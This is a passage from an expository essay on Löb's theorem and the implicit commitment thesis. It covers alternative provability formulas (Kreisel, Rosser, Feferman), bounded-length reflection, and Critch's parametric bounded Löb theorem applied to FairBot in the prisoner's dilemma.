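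Brauer's argument doesn't cover theories that we accept with less than certainty. For those, one could argue that it makes no sense to rely on a theory unless it is consistent. He replies that this gives us a practical reason to assume consistency, not evidence for it. Even the practical reason may not always hold, since an inconsistent theory might still serve us well if the shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write.

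Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that we can acquire a warranted belief in a theory's consistency without justifying it. On this view, doing mathematics with a theory presupposes its consistency, and we are entitled to that presupposition by default. Brauer accepts this argument but says that an entitlement is weaker than a justification.

Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), derive the commitment from two general principles. Roughly, the first is that rewriting a theory's axioms in an obviously equivalent form doesn't change what we are committed to. The second is that if the theory shows that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all among its axioms, we are committed to "for every n, A(n)". For each number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of C, then C". If n codes a proof of C, PA proves C, and if it doesn't, PA can confirm this by calculation. Adding all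 these statements to the axioms therefore doesn't change what PA proves or, by the first principle, what we are committed to. By the second principle, we are then committed to "for every n, if n codes a proof of C, then C", which is the reflection statement for C.

The second principle goes from a guarantee about each number to a claim about all numbers. PA can't take that step for its own consistency, so someone who doubts the thesis could reject the principle.

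### Accepting PA and nothing more

Walter Dean's main objection is that some people have coherent reasons to accept a theory without accepting anything beyond it. One such reason is Isaacson's thesis that PA has a special status among theories of arithmetic because it captures what we can see to be true from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Someone who accepts PA for this reason isn't obliged to accept statements that go beyond it. Brauer concedes that this view defeats the implicit commitment thesis in its most general form, though he thinks a slightly weaker form survives. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* proposes a compromise in which accepting a theory always brings a fixed minimum of commitments, and any others depend on why we accept it.

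Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, raises another problem, which he calls overthinking. The implicit commitment thesis also applies to the theories we get by adding reflection statements, so a person who accepts a reasonable theory might be committed to a long series of extensions, and eventually to a contradiction. PA* is a simple example, since it becomes inconsistent when we add the statement that it is consistent, although PA* was not a reasonable theory to begin with.

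In his better example, he adds a truth symbol to PA, along with natural axioms such as "'not A' is true exactly when A isn't", which also apply to sentences containing the truth symbol. The resulting theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic, and it can prove that the rules of logic preserve truth. He then adds the statement that everything the theory proves is true, does the same for the enlarged theory, and so on. At every finite stage, all the theorems about numbers are true. But the theory that combines all these stages proves that some number has a certain property, and also proves of each particular number that it doesn't. Adding one more such statement, this time about the combined theory, produces an outright contradiction.

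The ladder above PA avoids this, because if PA is sound, so are all the theories on the ladder. Halbach's example shows that adding "everything I have accepted so far is sound" isn't safe for every theory that looks harmless. He doesn't consider the objection decisive, since a defender of the thesis could say that Halbach's starting theory was unreasonable. But then we need to know what makes a theory reasonable, since it isn't enough for the theory to be consistent and its arithmetical theorems to be true.

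Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks that when we accept PA, we quickly also accept a theory of truth for it, or assume that a structure satisfying its axioms exists. We then informally prove that PA is sound, forget what we added, and think the conclusion was implicit in PA. If so, people do trust PA from outside PA, as the deflationary view claims, but only because they have accepted a stronger theory. They can then ask what justifies their trust in the stronger theory.

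## Whether the argument survives other provability formulas and limits on proof length

So far □A has meant that some number codes a proof of A, however long. But other formulas are true of exactly the same sentences, and no actual reasoner can read a proof of unlimited length. If Löb's theorem failed for one of those formulas, or for proofs below a certain length, an agent might be able to trust its own proofs.

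### Kreisel's answer to Henkin

The logician Georg Kreisel answered Henkin's question in 1953, two years before Löb. His answer was that it depends on the formula.

Prov(x) is the standard formula ∃p Prf(p, x), so □A is Prov(⌜A⌝). Kreisel accepted a formula P(x) as expressing provability if, for every sentence A, PA proves P(⌜A⌝) exactly when PA proves A. Prov(x) meets this condition if PA is 1-consistent. Kreisel found two formulas that also meet it, one for which PA proves "I am provable" and one for which PA refutes it. Halbach and Visser explain his result with simpler formulas that Henkin suggested.

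For both formulas, we need a sentence that contains a name for its own code. The numeral for that code is too long to use, but we can add a symbol for the function diag to the language. In the proof of the diagonal lemma, D then becomes C(diag(k)), where k is the code of C(diag(x)). The expression diag(k) is short, and its value is the code of D.

For the refutable case, we use this method to find an expression t whose value is the code of the following sentence, which we call S:

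t ≠ t and Prov(t).

The new provability formula is K(x), which stands for "x ≠ t and Prov(x)".

1. K passes Kreisel's test. For any sentence other than S, K agrees with Prov. PA refutes S, because t = t, so if PA is consistent it doesn't prove S. It also refutes K(t), so K gives the right answer for S too.
2. If we put t for x in K(x), we get "t ≠ t and Prov(t)", which is S.
3. So S is K(t), and t is the code of S. If K expresses provability, S states that S is provable, and PA refutes it.

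For the provable case, we start from the sentence "t = t or Prov(t)" and use "x = t or Prov(x)" as the provability formula. PA proves this sentence because t = t. By Löb's theorem, the standard formula also gives a provable sentence, but nobody knew that in 1953.

Löb's theorem fails for K. PA proves "if K(⌜S⌝), then S" because it refutes K(⌜S⌝), yet it doesn't prove S. K fails the derivability condition for modus ponens. PA proves 0 = 1 → S, since everything follows from 0 = 1. If K satisfied this condition, PA could prove that if 0 = 1 has a proof, then K holds of S. But PA proves that K doesn't hold of S, so it would also prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

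Henkin rejected both formulas in a 1954 review. He wrote that the formula for the provable case expresses that x is provable or equal to a certain number. That is a different proposition from "x is provable", even if the same sentences satisfy both. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, and Löb provided it.

Halbach and Visser point out that Kreisel had the harder claim to defend. To show that the answer depends on the formula, he needed both of his formulas to express provability. Löb needed only that every formula that expresses provability satisfies his conditions. His argument still holds if other formulas, such as x = x, satisfy them too.

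Kreisel's test is also too strict in some cases. PA* has the axiom that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that every sentence is provable in PA*. The standard formula for provability in PA* therefore fails the test, even though it correctly describes proofs in PA*.

### When a sentence refers to itself

The formula K also has a provable "I am provable" sentence. The usual diagonal construction, applied to K, gives a different expression s whose value is the code of K(s). PA proves s ≠ t by calculation, so K(s) is equivalent to Prov(s), which states that K(s) is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves K(s).

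Kreisel's result depended on both his formula and how he constructed his sentence. Halbach and Visser report that they later built another formula for which even the usual construction gives a refutable sentence. If we accept Kreisel's test, the choice of formula alone can change the answer.

*Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) states the standard of self-reference that Kreisel and Henkin were using. A sentence ascribes a property to itself if it has the form C(t) and the value of t is the code of C(t). This is stricter than the equivalence D ↔ C(⌜D⌝), and it excludes 0 = 0 as a case of "I am provable". But it still allows odd results. The sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)" contains t three times, and replacing one, two or all three with x gives seven formulas that the sentence ascribes to itself, including "x ≠ t and Prov(x)" and "t ≠ t and Prov(x)".

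We can also get a refutable sentence by keeping the formula and changing the codes. Suppose every expression has an even code. Then 7 is not the code of any expression, and PA refutes Prov(7). If we give the sentence Prov(7) the code 7 and leave all other codes alone, it contains the numeral for its own code and so ascribes provability to itself. PA still refutes it. Under the new codes, Prov no longer satisfies Löb's conditions.

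Grabmayr and Visser, in *Self-Reference Upfront*, study systems of codes with self-reference built in like this. The example of Prov(7) looks like cheating because we chose the code for this one purpose. Grabmayr and colleagues try to say what is wrong with it. They require a uniform method for finding t, one that treats every formula alike and uses only a few basic operations, such as substituting one expression into another or forming the name of an expression. Gödel's construction meets this requirement. A uniform method can still produce a sentence like Kreisel's if the codes are contrived enough, so they exclude such constructions by also requiring that the naming of expressions never runs in a circle. To exclude another construction of their own, they need the stronger requirement that chains of names always end.

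The danger from Löb's theorem doesn't depend on whether L is "really" about itself, because the theorem's proof uses only the equivalence L ↔ (□L → C). Some kind of self-reference may still be unavoidable. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports no convincing proof of the second incompleteness theorem that avoids it. Visser derived the theorem from Tarski's theorem on truth without self-reference, but Tarski's theorem has no convincing proof that avoids it either.

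### Rosser's formula

The formula that Rosser used to strengthen Gödel's first theorem is less contrived than K. Let R(x) be:

Some p codes a proof of x, and no number up to p codes a proof of the negation of x.

If PA is consistent, a provable sentence has no refutation at all, so R holds of exactly the sentences that PA proves. But PA proves ¬R(⌜0 = 1⌝), which looks like a statement of its own consistency:

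1. PA proves 0 ≠ 1. Let q be the code of a proof.
2. If R held of 0 = 1, some proof of 0 = 1 would have a code below q.
3. PA can check every number below q. If PA is consistent, none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1, and PA confirms this by calculation.
4. So PA proves that R doesn't hold of 0 = 1.

This gives no evidence that PA is consistent. Oberhoff notes that by Rosser's definition every theory is "consistent", even an inconsistent one. If a theory proves both A and its negation, only the one whose proof comes first satisfies R (treating "not not A" as A). The two therefore never both satisfy R, and PA can prove this with no assumptions about the theory.

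Rosser's formula R always satisfies the first derivability condition, that PA proves R(⌜A⌝) whenever it proves A. By Löb's theorem, R can't also satisfy both of the others, the condition for modus ponens and the condition □A → □□A. Some versions of the formula satisfy one of these two and some satisfy neither, because the order in which proofs appear depends on how we code them. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) collects these results.

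Either condition could fail. If R holds of A → B and of A, then B has a proof, but a proof of "not B" might come earlier. If R holds of A, then PA proves R(⌜A⌝) by calculation, but a proof of "not R(⌜A⌝)" might come earlier. Neither can happen if PA is consistent, but PA can't rule them out this way because it can't prove its own consistency.

Kurahashi also builds versions of R that satisfy the conditions Hilbert and Bernays published in 1939. Those conditions are therefore too weak to show that PA can't prove "0 = 1 is not provable", though they do show that PA can't prove "no sentence is provable together with its negation". For the standard formula, PA proves that these two consistency statements are equivalent, but the equivalence can fail for other formulas. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) compares several such statements and the version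 of the second incompleteness theorem that goes with each.

Two other logicians found formulas with the same effect. Under Andrzej Mostowski's formula, a proof counts only if it isn't a proof of 0 = 1. Feferman's formula restricts the list of axioms instead, and includes an axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. For each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, so it also proves that each axiom stays on the list. Any proof from this list uses axioms that are consistent by definition, so PA can prove that the whole list is consistent.

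| Formula | What it accepts | Does PA prove that it doesn't accept 0 = 1? | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any proof | No | None |
| K, after Kreisel | Any proof except one of S | No | Modus ponens |
| Mostowski's | Any proof except one of 0 = 1 | Yes | Modus ponens |
| Rosser's | A proof with no earlier refutation | Yes | Modus ponens, □A → □□A, or both |
| Feferman's | A proof from axioms that pass a consistency test | Yes | □A → □□A |

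If PA is consistent, the last three formulas accept exactly the theorems of PA, as the standard formula does.

Whether "I am provable" is itself provable also has no single answer for these formulas. Picollo points out in *Reference in Arithmetic* that both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0 are provably equivalent to their own provability in Rosser's sense. Halbach and Visser report that Feferman's formula has infinitely many such sentences, no two of them equivalent.

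### A defence or a change of subject

One could object that these formulas don't mean "provable". Picollo notes that logicians often treat Löb's conditions as part of the meaning of the word. On that view, a sentence built with Rosser's formula doesn't express its own provability, so results about it don't show a way around Löb's theorem.

Kreisel later defended a similar view, that a good statement of the second incompleteness theorem needs only conditions like those of Hilbert and Bernays. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) disagrees. It treats the conditions as a powerful lemma but holds that the theorem should be about formulas that intuitively express provability. The conditions alone don't seem to capture this, since x = x also satisfies them. In Q, which is roughly PA without induction, the usual formula describes proofs in the ordinary way, but Q is too weak for the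 usual derivation of the conditions.

A more practical test for an agent that acts on proofs is whether the formula describes what the agent does. If a successor at the dam acts on any proof it finds, the parent has to reason about □. To use a theorem about R instead, the parent would first have to prove that R accepts every proof the successor might find. Since PA proves that R accepts no proof of 0 = 1, this would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

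We could also rewrite the successor so that before it acts on a proof, it checks all earlier texts for a refutation. R would then accurately describe the successor, and the parent could prove that the successor never accepts 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the successor would never find a refutation, so the check, like the chicken rule, would never make a difference.

The parent would gain some reflection statements this way. PA proves "if R accepts 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", whereas by Löb's theorem it cannot prove the corresponding statement for □. The same holds for every other sentence that PA refutes. But the parent least needs the successor's judgement on these sentences, since it can already refute them itself.

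Changing the provability formula does not let a consistent theory prove all the reflection statements. If P satisfies just the first derivability condition and a theory proves "if P(⌜A⌝), then A" for every A, the Knower paradox makes the theory inconsistent. The derivation uses neither of the conditions that Rosser's formula can violate. The same paradox made Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge inconsistent.

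If we switch formulas but leave the agent alone, the new formula doesn't describe the proofs the agent accepts. Changing which proofs it accepts as well would protect it only against contradictions. That wouldn't help an agent that reasons in PA*, for example. If PA is consistent, so is PA*, so the agent would find no refutations and would still wait for a machine that never stops.

The forum post *Relativized Definitions as a Method to Sidestep the Löbian Obstacle* seeks a second provability formula that escapes Löb's theorem, and a way to establish within PA that the two formulas describe the same thing. PA can't prove them equivalent, because it would then prove its own consistency. The post therefore requires only that whatever satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, and that the new formula obeys every clause in the old one's definition. It sketches how a strong form of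 induction might achieve this, but its author hasn't formalised the construction and says in the comments that a step involving infinite ordinals may fail. Even if the construction works, the Knower paradox still rules out complete self-trust.

A general account of what makes a formula express provability would settle which replacement formulas are legitimate. Henkin asked for an axiomatic theory of this in 1954, but nobody has produced one. Kreisel kept hoping for a missing natural condition. If such an account implied the three derivability conditions for theories like PA, Löb's theorem would apply to every acceptable formula. A convincing counterexample to that conclusion would be a formula that accurately describes a usable proof checker and for which PA proves the reflection statements an agent needs, including those for sentences it hasn't decided.

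### Trust up to a fixed length

Now suppose we keep the standard formula but limit the length of proofs. Let □ₙA mean that A has a proof of at most n characters. For any fixed n and any sentence A, PA proves □ₙA → A:

1. There are only finitely many texts of at most n characters.
2. If one of them is a proof of A, PA proves A, and so it proves □ₙA → A.
3. If none of them is, PA can check them all and prove that □ₙA is false. It then proves □ₙA → A because the first half is false.

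This holds even if A is 0 = 1 (assuming PA is consistent), so PA can prove that none of its proofs of up to a million characters ends in a contradiction.

A proof that goes through the texts one by one would be far too long, because the thirteen symbols of Knight's scheme can form more than 10¹¹¹ texts of 100 characters. An agent that completed such a proof would also have examined everything its successor could ever prove, so it would have little need for the successor.

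There are much shorter proofs. A proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of limited complexity, so PA can use a truth formula for that limit to show that every line is true. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that PA can prove "there is no contradiction of at most n characters" in a proof whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

He also showed that the length can't grow more slowly than some smaller power of n. To see why, let Gₙ be a version of the Gödel sentence equivalent to "Gₙ has no proof of at most n characters". If Gₙ had such a proof, PA could also prove by calculation that the proof exists, which contradicts Gₙ. So if PA is consistent, Gₙ is true, and PA can prove it by checking every text of at most n characters, but every proof of Gₙ has more than n characters. PA can also prove, by the same argument, that if there is no contradiction up to a certain length,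 somewhat greater than n, then Gₙ holds. A very short proof that there is no such contradiction would therefore give a proof of Gₙ with at most n characters, and there isn't one.

In the dam example, an agent that reasons in PA can therefore approve a successor that also uses PA, as long as the successor ignores proofs longer than n characters. This is a special case of handing over to an agent with finitely many axioms, since a proof of at most n characters can't contain a longer axiom. But if the successor is to approve another agent with the same limit, its own proof that this is safe has to fit within n characters. We can't determine whether it can from Pudlák's result as stated here, but an exact bound for a particular proof system would settle the question. If the proof is always too long, each successor needs a lower limit than the one before.

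### Trust that holds for every length

An agent may not want to fix n in advance, for example because its successors will have faster computers. It would then want to prove:

For every n, if A has a proof of at most n characters, then A.

For each number n, PA proves that if A has a proof of length at most n, then A. Because every proof has a finite length, the single statement covering all n is equivalent to □A → A, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it proves A. Similarly, PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms but not its own consistency. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) also distinguishes consistency as a single sentence from consistency as a family of separate statements.

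That argument covers a single sentence A. For a program with an adjustable limit k, the relevant sentence may depend on k, such as "the program with limit k opens the valve". Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this case, but Critch proves a version that does in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that a machine can calculate from k.

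If PA proves "for every k, p(k) holds if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters", then for some number k̂, PA proves "p(k) holds for every k above k̂".

The theorem has conditions on how we write proofs and on how fast f grows:

- The proof system must write numbers compactly, as binary notation does, and allow abbreviations. A number k then takes about log k symbols instead of k strokes.
- Checking a proof inside PA makes it longer. Let E(n) be a length that is always enough to prove "A has a proof of at most n characters" when A does have one, and for PA to prove this fact about itself. Then f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c.

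Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n for a well-designed proof checker, though he gives only an estimate, not a proof. If so, f only has to grow faster than log k. The theorem holds for any E as long as f grows fast enough.

The proof follows Löb's, but it has to keep track of lengths.

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
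2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Then PA also has a proof, only slightly longer, of the conditional that L(k) is equivalent to. It can prove the first half of this conditional in at most E(g(k)) characters. Together these give a proof of p(k), and if k is large enough, it has fewer than f(k) characters.
3. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) follows.
4. So for all large k, if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is L(k). We have proved L(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
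5. To prove L(k) for one particular k, we take this general proof and fill in k. This adds at most a fixed amount plus about log k characters. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) characters.
6. So L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 4, p(k) follows for all large k.

The limit on length doesn't stop the argument at step 5, because the general proof stays the same length while the limit grows. Filling in k = 10¹⁰⁰, for instance, takes only 333 binary digits. Step 4 is also why PA has to prove the assumption for all k at once. If PA had only a separate proof for each k, and these proofs got longer and longer, there would be no general proof to fill in.

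### Programs that cooperate by proof

Critch's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will defect.

Now let the players be programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One known solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, but a copy with one extra comment in its code no longer counts, nor does the same program written in another language. Critch considers a more flexible program called FairBot:

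Look for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with this program. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

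Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself".

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
2. PA can establish this for every k by analysing the program. So it proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k)".
3. This is the assumption of Critch's theorem with f(k) = k. Since k grows much faster than log k, the condition on growth holds if E is anything like Critch's estimate.
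4. So PA proves p(k) for every k above some k̂.

For large k, then, both programs cooperate. This conclusion requires only that PA is consistent. If the programs defected, PA would contain a proof that they defect, obtained by tracing their finite computation, as well as the proof that they cooperate. An opponent also can't exploit FairBot. If the opponent defects and PA is consistent, PA has no proof that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

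Critch proves a similar result for any two programs, alike or not, that each cooperate when they find a proof that the other does. Their limits on proof length can differ as long as both are large enough, and each program must allow extra characters for an opponent with longer code. Here Löb's theorem produces an outcome that both players want, though Payor's lemma can also be used to prove this kind of cooperation.

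FairBot resembles the program that opened the valve, because each makes its own reflection statement true by acting on the proof. If we replace the valve program's oracle with a search through proofs of at most k characters, Critch's theorem also applies to that program, and for large k it opens the valve whatever the reasons against doing so. Limiting the proof search is not a general protection against problems like Troll Bridge either.

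A small change to FairBot makes the outcome worse. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Although this program cooperates by default, unlike FairBot, two copies of it defect against each other when k is large. The proof uses the same four steps, with p(k) as "this program defects against itself". Löb's theorem makes the programs do whatever they were written to do on finding a proof, so the designer has to choose that response with care.

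Critch proves that k̂ exists but does not calculate it, so we don't know how large k has to be. To find k̂ for a real proof checker, we would need an actual bound on E and the length N of the general proof. FairBot as written would also be impractically slow, since it may have to try every text of up to k characters. A practical version would need a better way to search, or someone would have to give it the proof to check. If k̂ were only a few thousand characters, real programs could cooperate this way, and the valve program could fail to weigh its reasons as its designer intended. If k̂ were too large for any computer, neither effect might ever occur in programs with realistic limits.
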